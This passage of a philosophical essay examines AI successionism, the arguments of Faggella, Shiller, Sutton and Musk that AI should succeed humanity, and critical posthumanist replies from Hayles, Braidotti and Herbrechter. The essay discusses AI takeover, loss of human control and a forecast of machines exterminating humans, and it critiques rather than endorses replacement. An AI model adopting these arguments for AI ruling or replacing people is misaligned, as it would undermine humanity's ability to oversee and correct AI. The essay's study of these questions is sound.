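Sutton's appeal to inevitability has a similar gap. If succession will happen whatever people do, there is no point in advising them not to resist. But if they could delay it by a thousand years, its eventual inevitability doesn't settle whether the delay would be good. Doctors treat pneumonia even though every patient eventually dies. Similarly, Torres concedes that the human species will disappear in the very long run, but notes that Verdon wants to build superintelligent machines as soon as possible.

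Sutton has called the transition "beyond good and bad". This is hard to reconcile with his remark, reported by Landymore, that it would be OK for humans to go if they were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". Calling one universe better than another requires a standard, and a chronological list of four ages does not provide one.

Successionists reject the idea that history ends with humans. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber says that humans "will not remain the crown of creation", but he still sees the universe as rising from lower complexity to higher. Medieval scholars arranged beings on a ladder that ran from stones through plants, animals and humans to angels. Successionists who appeal to cosmic history treat this ladder as a sequence in time, with AI in the angels' place at the top. Biologists find no such ladder in evolution, and bacteria have thrived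 for more than three billion years without evolving intelligence. Landymore also finds it odd that people who call humanity expendable give it a special role in the cosmos as the stepping stone to its successor, a view that is close to human exceptionalism.

### Higher value

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in humanity's place. AI researchers, philosophers and technologists discussed the idea at a 2025 symposium called "Worthy Successor". Faggella told Wired, whose report the Center for Genetics and Society reprints in part, that the event was about a "posthuman transition" and not about AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

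Samuel's Vox article describes a later symposium, held in September 2025. It opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protesting that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing", the role Faggella had ruled out.

Faggella starts from the claim that value does not depend on having a human body. He told the Wall Street Journal that the eternal home of moral value would not be "opposable thumbs". He then argues that minds differ in what they can value. An oyster cannot enjoy a string quartet or know that it is missing one, and people may likewise be unable to enjoy, or even know of, goods that a greater mind could reach. If such goods exist and are better than any that humans know, a future with only human lives would lack most of what could have made it good.

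John Stuart Mill reasoned similarly in the 1860s, when he ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body and wrote that it was better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. But he did not propose that fools should no longer be born. Goods beyond human reach may be a reason to create minds that can reach them, but they are a reason to replace humans only if humans and those minds cannot both exist.

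Faggella's definition also creates a difficulty because it makes people the judges of whether a successor is worthy. If they really cannot appreciate the goods a successor has found, they cannot tell whether those goods are better than music or only stranger, and a persuasive AI could win their consent without deserving it. If they can tell, human judgement is good enough to decide what the future should contain, and it is less clear why humans should stop deciding. His condition is at least demanding, since an AI that merely outcompeted everybody would fail it. This gives Faggella a reason to oppose the headlong development that Verdon welcomes.

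This argument keeps more of the old ranking than the other three do. Faggella no longer believes that humans are at the top, but he still thinks that greater minds have a better claim to direct the future. His view keeps Aristotle's principle that the higher should govern the lower, but places humans among the lower.

### Impartial welfare

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most careful argument for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He bases it on whose lives would go best, rather than on family ties or the direction of cosmic history.

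He assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in any morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness and the capacity for joy. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out humanity's faults, because a designer need not copy what evolution produced. Evolution favoured traits that helped people's ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so humans age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly.

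The moral premise needs more argument, and Shiller begins with a claim most people accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. His example is climate change. But it is unclear who the victims are, a puzzle philosophers call the non-identity problem. A century of heavy coal use would affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so different people would be alive in 2200 than if we had not used the coal. If their lives are worth living, they cannot complain that the coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Most people still think the policy would be wrong, seemingly because they care how well off future people are, whoever those people turn out to be.

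Shiller argues that our reason to avoid harming the future is also a reason to benefit it. His Future Beneficence Principle holds that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so while sacrificing comparatively little themselves, even if this changes who will exist. He doubts that the difference between harming and failing to help matters much when each choice brings a different population into existence and there is no fixed group to harm or help. He adds that nearly every policy with large effects on the distant future will do some harm and some good, so anyone who gave special weight to the harm would have to reject many policies that do more good than harm overall.

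The conclusion follows once resources are limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the land and energy that keep a thousand people at a well-being of six out of ten could keep three thousand artificial beings at nine. Giving those resources to the artificial beings would raise both total and average well-being. Shiller thinks that people should then "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the resources to their artificial successors.

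Shiller does not mean that anyone should be killed or coerced. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans could live comfortably with their artificial progeny. People who want natural children may have a right to them. Shiller leaves open whether replacement is a duty and says only that it would be the "good and decent thing" to do. Torres, writing in Truthdig, presents Shiller as favouring human extinction without mentioning these limits. Shiller also allows that readers may treat the argument as a reductio, which shows that at least one of its assumptions must be false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion.

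Some people will object that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. Shiller replies that designers could include as much imperfection as is good for a life, and that humans are unlikely to have received the ideal amount by luck. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller expects that building good lives from scratch will be easier than repairing existing bodies, and notes that even a perfected human would need food and space. He tells those who value diversity that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do. He would also accept keeping a token number of humans in small communities if the species has value in itself.

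People in those communities would live somewhat like giant pandas today, and whoever ran the reserve would decide their future. Krook's objection to a benevolent guardian would apply no matter how happy they were. Shiller lists free will among the things artificial minds could have, but does not ask whether the remaining humans would govern themselves.

Shiller may also underestimate the sacrifice involved. His principle applies only where the sacrifice is comparatively small, and he thinks it could be, since nobody has to die early. But many people's projects assume that other people will come later. Someone who restores a village church or compiles a dictionary of a dying language expects future people to use it. How much that person loses depends on whether the artificial heirs would want the church or the dictionary, and Shiller does not require that they do. There is also a practical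 problem, because he rules out force. If even a small minority went on having large families, their descendants could repopulate the planet within a few centuries.

Shiller names three ways a sceptic might reject the argument. She could deny that people will ever create artificial minds, or that they will ever know they have. She could hold that we owe future generations very little, which Shiller considers an extreme view. Or she could deny that anything can replace what is valuable in humans. The argument depends most on this last question of replaceability.

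Shiller takes more from the rejection of human exceptionalism than the others do. He compares attachment to one's own species to bias in favour of one's own sex or race, and asks readers to set it aside. In principle he does not rank beings by intelligence, because he cares about how well a life goes, but his picture of a good life brings back some of that ranking. His successors could be rational, wise, emotionally stable and eternally healthy, much like the "Man" whom Braidotti criticises. In a footnote, he calls the eradication of all animal life on Earth about as plausible a goal as his main proposal. It would end the suffering of wild animals and free more resources for artificial beings, but it is far from Herbrechter's multispecies justice.

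### Why the idea spreads

People in AI companies find successionism attractive despite the gaps in these arguments. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, *Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, argues that it appeals to them because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People who build advanced AI usually know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to see themselves as good. Others are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or find that their fears about AI clash with a lifelong belief that technology makes life better. A story that presents humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable can comfort all of them. Kulveit thinks this story can arise without anyone deliberately inventing it, because people recombine familiar ideas, such as human wickedness, the widening circle of moral concern and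 the march of history, and repeat the combinations that make them feel better.

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but his theory does not show this, because people can adopt a true belief for comfort. Some people who fear AI may likewise be drawn to their belief because they enjoy knowing about a catastrophe that everyone else ignores. The theory is also more convincing about engineers at companies whose leaders say their product might kill everyone than about Moravec or Shiller. Moravec was already cheerful about the end of humanity in the 1980s, when few of his colleagues worried about AI risk, and Shiller wrote as a philosopher with no AI product to excuse.

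Some AI researchers apparently explain their opponents' views in the same way. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality whom Landymore quotes, says these researchers believe that people who favour humans over AI have caught "a reprehensible mind virus". Each side can then dismiss the other's view as an infection instead of answering it. Lanier thinks that few people hold the successionist view, but that some of them are very influential.

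### Musk's bootloader and Torres's complaint

Musk took humanity's side in the quarrel with Page, but his later statements are harder to place. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* opens with his August 2014 post hoping that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". Musk added that it was unfortunately more and more likely that they were, according to the Spanish translation in Alvy's *Superinteligencias futuras* (2015). By early 2026 he had dropped the hope and said that humans "are just" the bootloader, according to The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026). In October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for a bootloader.

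Torres collects some of the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk, the richest man in the world, was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood him to be saying that people are building a successor species. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder account, in which Musk had recast his old warning but still worried about safety.

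His other remarks in 2026 support both readings. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a long interview that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. But according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026), Musk told The Economist that everyone could have a high income in an age of abundance, which would require humans to survive. In the same interview he said it was hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of humans, and expected humans to lose meaningful control within ten years. He put the chance that AI would contribute to human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and argued that, since nobody can realistically stop the technology, it is better to keep building and hope. This sounds more like resignation to disempowerment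 than a wish for replacement. The October post goes further, because it defines success by a standard that humanity could meet before dying out.

Torres had argued in Truthdig, well before the post, that Musk never objected to humanity being replaced and cared only about what would replace it. Musk's company Neuralink aims to merge human brains with AI, which Torres sees as a step towards a posthuman species. With such plans in mind, Torres complains that the word "successionism" leaves out people who want to become the successors themselves. Torres compares the AI systems that successionists want to "an invasive species let loose on an island". Sam Altman, by contrast, has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain after his death. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds might someday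 help humanity escape its physical limits.

Torres is right that the two hopes differ, and they also need different arguments. A woman who wants to upload her mind need not believe that AI is worthier than she is, or that other beings' happiness could make up for the loss of her own. She wants her own life to continue in another form, and she might be appalled to fade away like the parents Moravec describes.

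Torres also objects to how some of these writers use the word "humanity". They apply it to any descendants with capacities such as consciousness, so the biological species could disappear without this counting as "human extinction". On this definition, someone can campaign against human extinction without minding whether *Homo sapiens* survives. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, treats extinction as a catastrophe but writes that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy".

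Torres grants that a person could want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, but considers this "coexistence view" implausible because posthumans would have no use for people who took up valuable resources. This is a guess about how the powerful would treat those they do not need, though a reasonable one given how humans have treated other species. It does not follow that everyone who hopes for digital minds wants the rest of humanity gone. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never publicly say that humanity should die out, and the passages Torres quotes from him express no such wish. Torres's preferred label, "pro-extinctionist", can therefore mislead too, because it implies that people want the extinction that Torres only expects their plans to cause.

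## Critical posthumanists who reject replacement

Moravec's *Mind Children*, in which he welcomed machines as humanity's grown-up offspring, also provoked one of the founding books of critical posthumanism. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) recalls enjoying his inventive robots until she reached a scene that he offered as a hope but she calls a nightmare. A robot surgeon purees a patient's brain, reading the information in each layer as it strips the layer away and copying it into a computer. When the skull is empty, the patient wakes up inside the computer with his mind unchanged.

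Critical posthumanists who share Hayles's reaction have given up the idea that humans rank above other beings, so they need another reason to reject replacement. Most have one, but the reasons vary by author, and some have little to do with AI taking over. Hayles denies that a computer could carry on a human life unchanged, yet she also rejects the demand that humans stay in control.

### Hayles on minds without bodies

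Moravec's scene relies on two assumptions: that a mind can leave its body, and that it remains the same mind elsewhere. Hayles traces both to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s. Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information as separate from whatever carries it. This definition was useful to engineers, because the same message can travel along a wire or through the air. But Hayles argues that researchers then began to treat people as messages. In the 1950s Wiener proposed that one could, in theory, telegraph a human being, and Moravec later held that a person's identity is a pattern of information that a computer could store as well as a body can.

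Hayles thinks a mind can't be copied out of its body without loss, because what a creature can think depends on the body that does the thinking. In *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview with Damiani (2025), she describes the "nonconscious cognition" that lets people sit in a chair or bring a fork to their mouths without thinking about it. It draws on the senses, including internal ones that register what the gut is doing, and passes only some of this to consciousness. A copy of only the conscious mind would leave out much of what feeds it.

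Moravec could answer that the surgeon should also scan the rest of the body and simulate the gut. Hayles's history does not refute him, because an idea can be true wherever it came from. But it does expose a weakness in his story. He simply asserts that the patient wakes up unchanged, which is the point in dispute, and nobody can perform the operation to find out.

Hayles also argues that Moravec is too much of a humanist. She borrows from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found in Hobbes and Locke a picture of each person as "the proprietor of his own person or capacities". Someone who owns his body as he owns a house can imagine leaving it. Moravec keeps this idea of the person as an owner and replaces the body with something more durable. Hayles therefore thinks the danger comes from combining the posthuman with the old liberal idea of the self, not from the posthuman as such.

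She argues that the posthuman marks "the end of a certain conception of the human", not the end of humanity. She writes that this conception fitted, at best, the few people with enough wealth, power and leisure to think of themselves as directing their own lives by will alone. She wants a version of the posthuman that accepts death and recognises that human life depends on a complicated material world.

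Hayles's argument from embodiment is strongest against people who hope to become digital posthumans themselves. If uploading destroys the person, universal uploading would kill everyone. The argument is much weaker against Shiller, whose artificial successors are new minds rather than copies of old ones. Hayles also cannot object that AI systems have no bodies, because in a short account of her later book *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she credits intelligent machines with their own form of embodiment, made up of sensors, actuators and computing hardware.

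### Whether humans were ever in control

In the conclusion of *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles imagines a world in which machines make many decisions that people never notice. Her example from the 1990s is software that learns to sort a user's email. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had foreseen such a world in the 1970s. He argued that judgement is a uniquely human function that people must not hand over to computers.

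Hayles first replies that computers were already making some sophisticated judgements, occasionally more accurately than people. Weizenbaum could accept this, since he thought that people had an ethical duty to keep control however well the programs worked. Her main reply is that this duty depends on the assumption that conscious agency is the essence of being human, so that anyone who shares it with a machine gives up part of her humanity. On the posthuman view, conscious agency "has never been 'in control'". Actions come about through many interacting processes in bodies and their surroundings, and people afterwards tell themselves a flattering story in which their conscious will was in charge.

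She supports this with a study of navigation on large ships by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. The crew work out the ship's position together, using charts, instruments and established routines. When the steering system on one navy vessel suddenly failed, the navigators had to calculate their position with charts and pocket calculators, and according to Hutchins the group found a workable method before any individual member did. Hayles concludes that people have been building such systems for thousands of years. In her view, working in partnership with intelligent machines continues this, and is hardly a "usurpation" of human rights and responsibilities.

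This fairly corrects anyone who thinks people used to make decisions unaided. But every sailor wanted the ship to arrive safely, and no chart or calculator could prevent the captain from turning back. If a new navigation system prevented him from changing course, the thinking on board would be just as distributed as before, but the crew would have lost important control over where the ship went. Hayles writes elsewhere in the book that agency and choice deserve "serious consideration" in a posthuman setting, but she does not say how much of either people should insist on keeping.

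Critics expect critical posthumanists to give up human control because posthumanists don't think humans have a special rank. This comes close to describing Hayles's position in 1999, but she gave up human control because she thought nobody had ever had it.

### Bacteria, machines and a gloomier forecast

Hayles wrote *Bacteria to AI* to attack the belief that humans dominate the planet because they think better than everything else. She connects this belief to the ecological crisis, because people who consider themselves superior also feel entitled to use up the Earth. Her alternative is an "integrated cognitive framework", which separates cognition from consciousness. In the Damiani interview she explains that every living thing has to take in information from its environment, interpret it and act on it to survive. Doing this counts as cognition, and most creatures that do it are not conscious.

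The framework therefore includes people, porpoises, plants and bacteria. Hayles also includes viruses, which many biologists do not consider alive, and AI systems. Catherine Bowden's review for the British Society for Literature and Science, *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, describes one of the book's main examples. When a virus attacks, some bacteria copy part of its DNA and use the copy to find and destroy the virus if it returns. Scientists adapted this mechanism into the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which doctors have used to treat sickle cell disease. Hayles regards the treatment as joint work by scientists and bacteria, because neither could have produced it alone.

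Each kind of cognition has its own *umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a species' senses and abilities construct it. A tick's world contains warmth and the smell of skin but no landscape. A language model's world consists largely of relations between words. In *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Hayles argues that language models create real meaning from these relations, for instance by learning that "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". But they have never moved through a physical environment or taken a breath to speak a line of poetry, and she likens talking with them to communicating with aliens.

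None of this gives people a reason to prefer themselves to AI. Hayles wants people to respect the worlds of AI systems and other species, and according to Bowden, she would also let AI systems work on the problems that interest them and refuse the rest. But her framework removes one of the successionists' best reasons for preferring AI. If thinking better than bacteria does not entitle humans to rule the Earth, thinking better than humans would not entitle AI to rule it. Faggella's argument requires a scale of minds with his worthy successor at the top, which Hayles's framework does not provide.

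She also leaves more room for the individual than some theorists of entanglement do. On The Good Robot, she says that porpoises, weasels and parrots all act as individuals, and that what organisms decide to do generally serves their own survival. In the Damiani interview, she gives Tolstoy's Anna Karenina as an exception, because she throws herself under a train. The decision can hardly have been made by her gut bacteria, since they die with her. Hayles accepts that humans have abilities no other species has, such as composing symphonies and sending rockets to the moon, but she does not think these entitle humans to dominate. She also wants to keep part of liberal humanism, because wage labourers were better off than serfs. These concessions allow her to say that if AI destroyed humanity, the losers would be a great many individual organisms that were trying to stay alive.

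Hayles calls the relationship between people and intelligent machines "technosymbiosis". In biology, symbiosis means two species living in close association, whether or not both benefit. The term covers a tick living on a cow as well as an egret that helps the cow by eating insects off its back. Hayles tells The Good Robot that technosymbiosis likewise includes the possibility of harm.

Hayles considers two predictions about the future of humans and machines. The biologist Lynn Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan thought machines had a less bleak future than humans. James Lovelock, who proposed that the Earth regulates itself like a living thing, imagined machines that write their own code and become "entirely free of human commands", but still want human help in keeping the planet cool. Hayles calls Lovelock's hope "wistful". She thinks such machines would be far more likely to try to exterminate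 humans "as soon as possible", given what people have done to the climate.

This forecast is striking because she had described partnership so calmly in 1999. Her argument for it is thin, because she doesn't explain why machines would care about the climate or hold people's record against them. Machines that needed people to run power stations and repair data centres would also have a reason to keep them around. Hayles says that in technosymbiosis each side depends on the other. If so, the danger would come when machines no longer needed people but people still needed machines. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar fear for citizens whose government no longer needs their labour.

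Hayles therefore does discuss the loss of human control, but she treats it mainly as a threat to survival. After calling prediction a risky game, she says people already know that algorithms shape human decisions at many levels and that human agency is far from free. She reports this as a fact, without protesting. In the two interviews she speaks of serious and even existential risks, and she tells Damiani that it is a "disastrous mistake" to think human agency is the only kind at work. She does not ask in either interview that people keep the final say.

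### Braidotti on who owns the future

Rosi Braidotti is more interested in who controls the machines. In an essay for the Berggruen Institute, she accuses transhumanists of being "post-anthropocentric and neo-humanist at the same time". They are post-anthropocentric about intelligence, because they think computers have advantages over the human brain, but they remain humanists about values and say they want to complete the rationalist project of the European Enlightenment.

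Braidotti calls this a contradiction, but a person can consistently believe that reason is the highest good and that machines will have more of it. Much of the successionist case combines these beliefs. She has, however, found a continuity that its supporters tend to overlook. Transhumanists promise to improve "humanity" without asking whether the improved version will exclude the same people as the old ideal of "Man" did.

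Her objection therefore rests largely on justice among humans. New technologies arrive in a world that already has hierarchies of sex and race and an extraordinary concentration of profits. She cites the economist Yanis Varoufakis's term "technofeudalism", which compares the owners of digital platforms to feudal lords, and names Elon Musk as the transhumanists' most visible political spokesman. The notes to her episode of the podcast Extrapolate with Rob Hof go further, describing transhumanism as an attempt by technology oligarchs to replace democracy with "hierarchical, enslaved societies".

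With her slogan, "we are in this together, though we are not all one and the same", she answers an objection from her own side. In a profile by the Harvard Graduate School of Design, published ahead of a lecture there in 2019, she describes women, colonised people and descendants of slaves who ask why they should care about humanity's crisis when nobody ever considered them fully human. She respects the question but thinks the danger is too widely shared for anyone to stand aside. The second half of the slogan recognises that the danger does not affect everyone equally. If AI systems took over most paid work, for example, a shareholder and a call-centre worker would both live in the new economy, but only the call-centre worker would have lost their livelihood.

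Braidotti also uses "replace" more broadly than most people who worry about AI. She writes in the Berggruen Institute essay that biotechnology and information technology replace living matter as well as improve it, in humans and in other beings. Companies can then sell bits of human and nonhuman life alike, which she calls a paradoxical "new equality of exploitation". On this view, a patented crop that displaces a wild plant and an AI system that displaces a clerk are part of the same problem.

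As a remedy, she wants people to decide "collectively and democratically" how to regulate these technologies. Communities could choose different ways of living with machines, and some could refuse. "Some Earthlings may choose democratically not to be enhanced," she writes. This is perhaps her best argument against replacement, although she aims it at enhancement. A village that votes against brain implants can go on living beside a city that voted for them, but it cannot opt out of an AI takeover, after which its votes would no longer affect what happens.

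According to *Ecosystem Rather than an Ego System* (2023), Freie Universität Berlin's report on a lecture Braidotti gave that June, she rejects the ideology of the technology industry but rejects fear-mongering even more, because she considers it characteristic of fascist thinking. The report paraphrases her as saying that fear of a future ruled by machines is unnecessary, since machines are already inseparable from daily life. She told the audience that losing one's phone is like losing one's memory.

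As reported, this is a poor argument. People depend on their phones without taking orders from them, and a patient may depend on a pacemaker for her life without being ruled by it. Braidotti's point works against someone who wants to live without machines, but neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Krook propose that. She may also draw the line between human and machine rulers too sharply. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the companies and governments that adopt AI could later lose control of it themselves, so someone who worries only about the oligarchs could miss the point at which the oligarchs no longer decide anything.

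Braidotti's philosophy contains a tension about human extinction. She urges people to make friends with death and dismisses Silicon Valley's dreams of immortality. In the Harvard Graduate School of Design profile, life is a "cosmic energy" that carries on after each person dies, in the Earth, in other species and in technology. A successionist could agree with all of this and conclude that life would carry on perfectly well in machines after the last human had died. Braidotti instead says that people must act on the crisis because they owe it to their own continued existence and to future generations. Here she follows Spinoza, who held that everything strives to persevere in its being.

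The obligation to future generations commits her to preventing extinction. She also denies in the Berggruen essay that her philosophy puts all beings on one level. Her philosophy allows people to value what is specific to humans, including their pleasures, without making humans the measure of everything else. She can therefore mourn a world without people, even if life in her broad sense continued there.

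### Herbrechter on not arguing oneself out of the picture

Herbrechter addresses AI more directly than the others do. He thinks critical posthumanists should keep decentering the human, but that humans have a "special responsibility" not to "argue themselves out of the picture" at a time of crisis. Humans now have enough power to decide the fate of most of the planet's inhabitants, and somebody has to make those decisions well.

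This responsibility does not require superiority. A driver who knocks down a cyclist has to call an ambulance because he caused the accident and has a phone, not because he is a better person. Herbrechter realises that talk of human responsibility for the planet can still sound like "the ultimate hubris". Such talk might also support a conclusion he rejects, that people should hand the job over to an AI system if it could look after the planet better than they do. He mentions people who think humans should abdicate for their own good and the planet's.

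His reasons for refusing are mostly political. He argues that AI systems gain power only because particular people and companies give it to them. In his view, they do this because the result looks profitable or "cool", and they cannot be trusted to have the planet's interests at heart. He suspects that the heads of the technology companies see humanity as a bad driver and expect the world to be safer once they have removed humans from the wheel.

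He also warns that each time people accept that AI has become as good as humans at something, they give up a piece of themselves and fall deeper into what Kant called self-inflicted immaturity, the habit of letting others do one's thinking. This resembles Krook's fear about lost skills but overstates it. Chess players have known since the 1990s that computers can beat the best of them, and they have gone on playing and improving. People lose a skill when they stop using it, and they can admit that a machine is better without stopping. Herbrechter adds that AI is still "pretty 'stupid'" and unlikely to replace humans unless they let it. He would do better not to rely on this judgement, because his other reasons would apply even more strongly to a clever AI.

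His most useful idea for the debate about disempowerment comes in a passage on climate technology. He wants people to favour technologies that give them "the widest range of future decision-making" for protecting the biosphere on behalf of humans and nonhumans. A permanent transfer of power to AI would fail this test even if the AI governed well at first, because people could not change course if it later governed badly. Sienicki and Sienicki express a similar concern through their probability of recovery, without drawing on posthumanist theory.

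Herbrechter extends solidarity to other living things because they share embodiment and mortality with people. Asked whether this could include "technological" life forms, he answers "possibly", as long as they are not put above biodiversity and the need to preserve it. On these terms, Larry Page's digital minds could join other living things but not replace them. The condition also rules out Shiller's suggestion that eradicating animal life might be as plausible a goal as replacing humans. But it offers humans little protection on its own. People are one species among millions and destroy many of the others, so a machine whose only goal was biodiversity might aim for far fewer people. Herbrechter avoids this result because his multispecies justice covers humans too.

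Herbrechter and Hayles disagree about whether culture without people could be worthwhile. Hayles has read AI-written novels that make no sense by human standards, and she tells Damiani that they may point towards an aesthetic humans have no insight into. Herbrechter thinks literature and art presuppose human readers and viewers, whoever or whatever makes the work, and asks what the point would be otherwise. This gives him another reason to regret a world without humans, while Hayles's view leaves open the possibility, raised by Faggella, that greater minds could enjoy goods that people can't recognise.

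### The ideas that theory gave to capitalism

Herbrechter also concedes a point to the critics. He recalls that theorists in the 1980s and 1990s celebrated hybrids and broken boundaries to loosen oppressive categories of sex and race, but were a little naive about the economy. Companies profited from the same variety because it gave them new identities to sell to, and the celebration lost its political force while inequality and pollution grew. The heads of technology companies love the idea of becoming cyborgs, and Herbrechter writes that posthumanists often remain blind to their own part in promoting technological capitalism by continuing to "give it ideas".

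Herbrechter particularly blames the doctrine, held by many posthumanists, that technology made humans what they are because early hominids developed hands, brains and language along with their tools. He calls the uncritical use of this claim a bit of an own goal. A transhumanist can accept it and reply that a species which has always been technological has no reason to resist becoming more so.

The admission is hard to assess as history, because Herbrechter names no engineer or investor who got the idea of replacing humans from a posthumanist. The successionists discussed earlier appeal to Darwin, thermodynamics and the growth of intelligence, not to Haraway. The admission is more damaging as a point about logic. Herbrechter concedes that the two main ideas of critical posthumanism, the critique of anthropocentrism and the claim that humans are entangled with nonhumans, can each lead to very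 different politics. Entanglement with microbes helps people digest food, but it also gave them COVID-19. Likewise, showing that people are entangled with AI does not establish whether the arrangement is good for them.

So decentering alone does not produce an objection to replacement, and each of these authors has to add something to it. Herbrechter thinks a "new humanism" of the kind Vox calls for would revive the ideology under which technological capitalism came to dominate. He recommends scepticism about technology instead, and advises readers not to trust anyone, "be they humans, machines or cyborgs".

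### Haraway's dogs and Wolfe's mortal animals

Donna Haraway's 1985 "Cyborg Manifesto" used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to mock the idea that nature had fixed what women, men and animals must be. As Herbrechter points out, this cyborg is still a living body with technology added, so it is very different from Moravec's patient. Haraway later turned to companion species such as dogs, and to "making kin" with creatures outside one's own family and species. Herbrechter reads this change as a strategic decision to side with whatever seems most threatened or most worth preserving.

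Haraway also replaced "autopoiesis", a biological term for the way organisms make themselves, with "sympoiesis", or making together. Dogs and people, for instance, have shaped each other over thousands of years of living together. Hayles uses the idea but warns, in the Damiani interview, against completely dissolving the boundary between an organism and its environment, because that would hide the ways creatures act for themselves. Haraway's loyalty to the threatened could extend to humans if AI systems drove them towards extinction, although she did not design it for a contest between humans and AI, and people have done most of the threatening so far.

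Cary Wolfe draws the sharpest contrast between posthumanism and transhumanism. In *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010), he argues that transhumanists intensify humanism because they still want reason to free itself from the animal body. His own posthumanism begins from the vulnerability and mortality that humans share with other animals, so it rejects the ideal of a posthuman without a body. He even objects that Hayles's word "posthuman" suggests too much of the disembodiment she criticises. His argument gives people much more reason to reject becoming machines than to fear machines that were never human.

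### Which grounds apply to an AI takeover

The reasons these authors give fall into five groups.

| Ground | Who relies on it | Does it address AI takeover? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embodiment: a human mind cannot simply move into a machine | Hayles, Wolfe | Directly if people are to survive as uploads; hardly at all if new AI systems replace them |
| Survival: organisms strive to go on living | Hayles, Braidotti | Directly if AI threatens to kill people; not if it only rules them |
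| Dependence on other life: people need the living world and owe it care | Hayles, Herbrechter, Haraway | Only by extension |
| Justice among humans: no group should rule or speak for the rest | Braidotti | Directly against the owners of AI; by extension against AI itself |
| Responsibility: people must answer for what they have done to the planet | Herbrechter, Braidotti | Directly in Herbrechter, who wants AI to assist people and not replace them |

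The argument from dependence on other life needs the most extension. It is a strong objection to an AI economy that covers farmland and forest with data centres and power plants. But it does not count against an AI that restores the forests and lets humanity die out, unless someone adds that humans are also part of the living world and that their extinction would be a loss too. Haraway and Herbrechter would surely add this, but they would be drawing on solidarity or justice to do so.

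Braidotti's argument from justice can be extended to rule by AI, because it doesn't depend on the ruler being human. She objects to rule by a few technology companies because most people would have no say in it. They would have no more say if the companies' AI systems ruled instead of the companies, and arguably less, since a court can still summon human owners.

The hardest case for all these writers is the benevolent AI in Teslo's story, especially if it also looked after the oceans better than people ever have. Embodiment, survival and dependence on other life give no clear reason to resist it. Braidotti's demand for democratic decision still applies, because a government that nobody can vote out isn't democratic, even if it governs well. Herbrechter's wish to keep future decisions open and his warning about immaturity also still apply. Hayles has the least to say against such an AI, since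 in 1999 she thought people had only ever imagined they were in charge.

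## Theorists who accept or welcome the end of humanity

Hayles, Braidotti and Herbrechter would all regret the end of humanity. Some other theorists share much of their criticism of humanism but would accept human extinction, or decline to call it bad. These theorists are the critics' best evidence, because their views suggest that someone who starts by rejecting human superiority can end up accepting human extinction.

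The strength of the evidence depends on what each writer claims. A theorist can predict human extinction, consider it acceptable, or urge people to bring it about. Readers can also easily mistake a theorist who wants to abolish the idea of the human for one who wants there to be no more humans. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a New Atlantis review of Kirsch's book, notes this ambiguity in the environmental antihumanists Kirsch discusses.

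### MacCormack on dying out for other life

Patricia MacCormack, a professor of continental philosophy at Anglia Ruskin University in England, argues in *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020) that the human should end "both conceptually as exceptionalized and actually as a species" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). She proposes that everyone stop having children. She does not want anyone to die early, and she hopes the last humans will spend their lives caring for one another and for other creatures. She says the plan is not eugenics because it would apply to everyone.

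MacCormack argues for human extinction because of the harm humans do to the rest of life. Anglia Ruskin University's *Manifesto sets out radical solution to the ecological crisis facing the Earth* (2020) presents extinction as her answer to that crisis. Decentering humans supports part of her argument, because if humans have no special rank, their wish to continue does not automatically outweigh the interests of the animals they displace. But decentering alone does not justify extinction, since someone who gives a hen's interests the same weight as her neighbour's still has to count her neighbour's. MacCormack reaches her conclusion by adding that humans are "parasitic" as a species, so that the damage comes from what they are and will last as long as they do.

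This added premise is doubtful. A tapeworm has no other way to live, but human societies have differed enormously in how much they destroy. In *The End of Man*, Zylinska lists alternatives that theorists have proposed to "Anthropocene", the term for a geological epoch shaped by humans, including "Capitalocene", "Plantationocene" and "Eurocene". These theorists complain that the original name perpetuates inequality and injustice. If plantations and oil companies did most of the damage, the obvious remedy is to change how people farm and produce energy. MacCormack could reply that people have known this for decades and mostly haven't changed. That would be a good reason for pessimism about politics, but it would not show that humans are parasites by nature.

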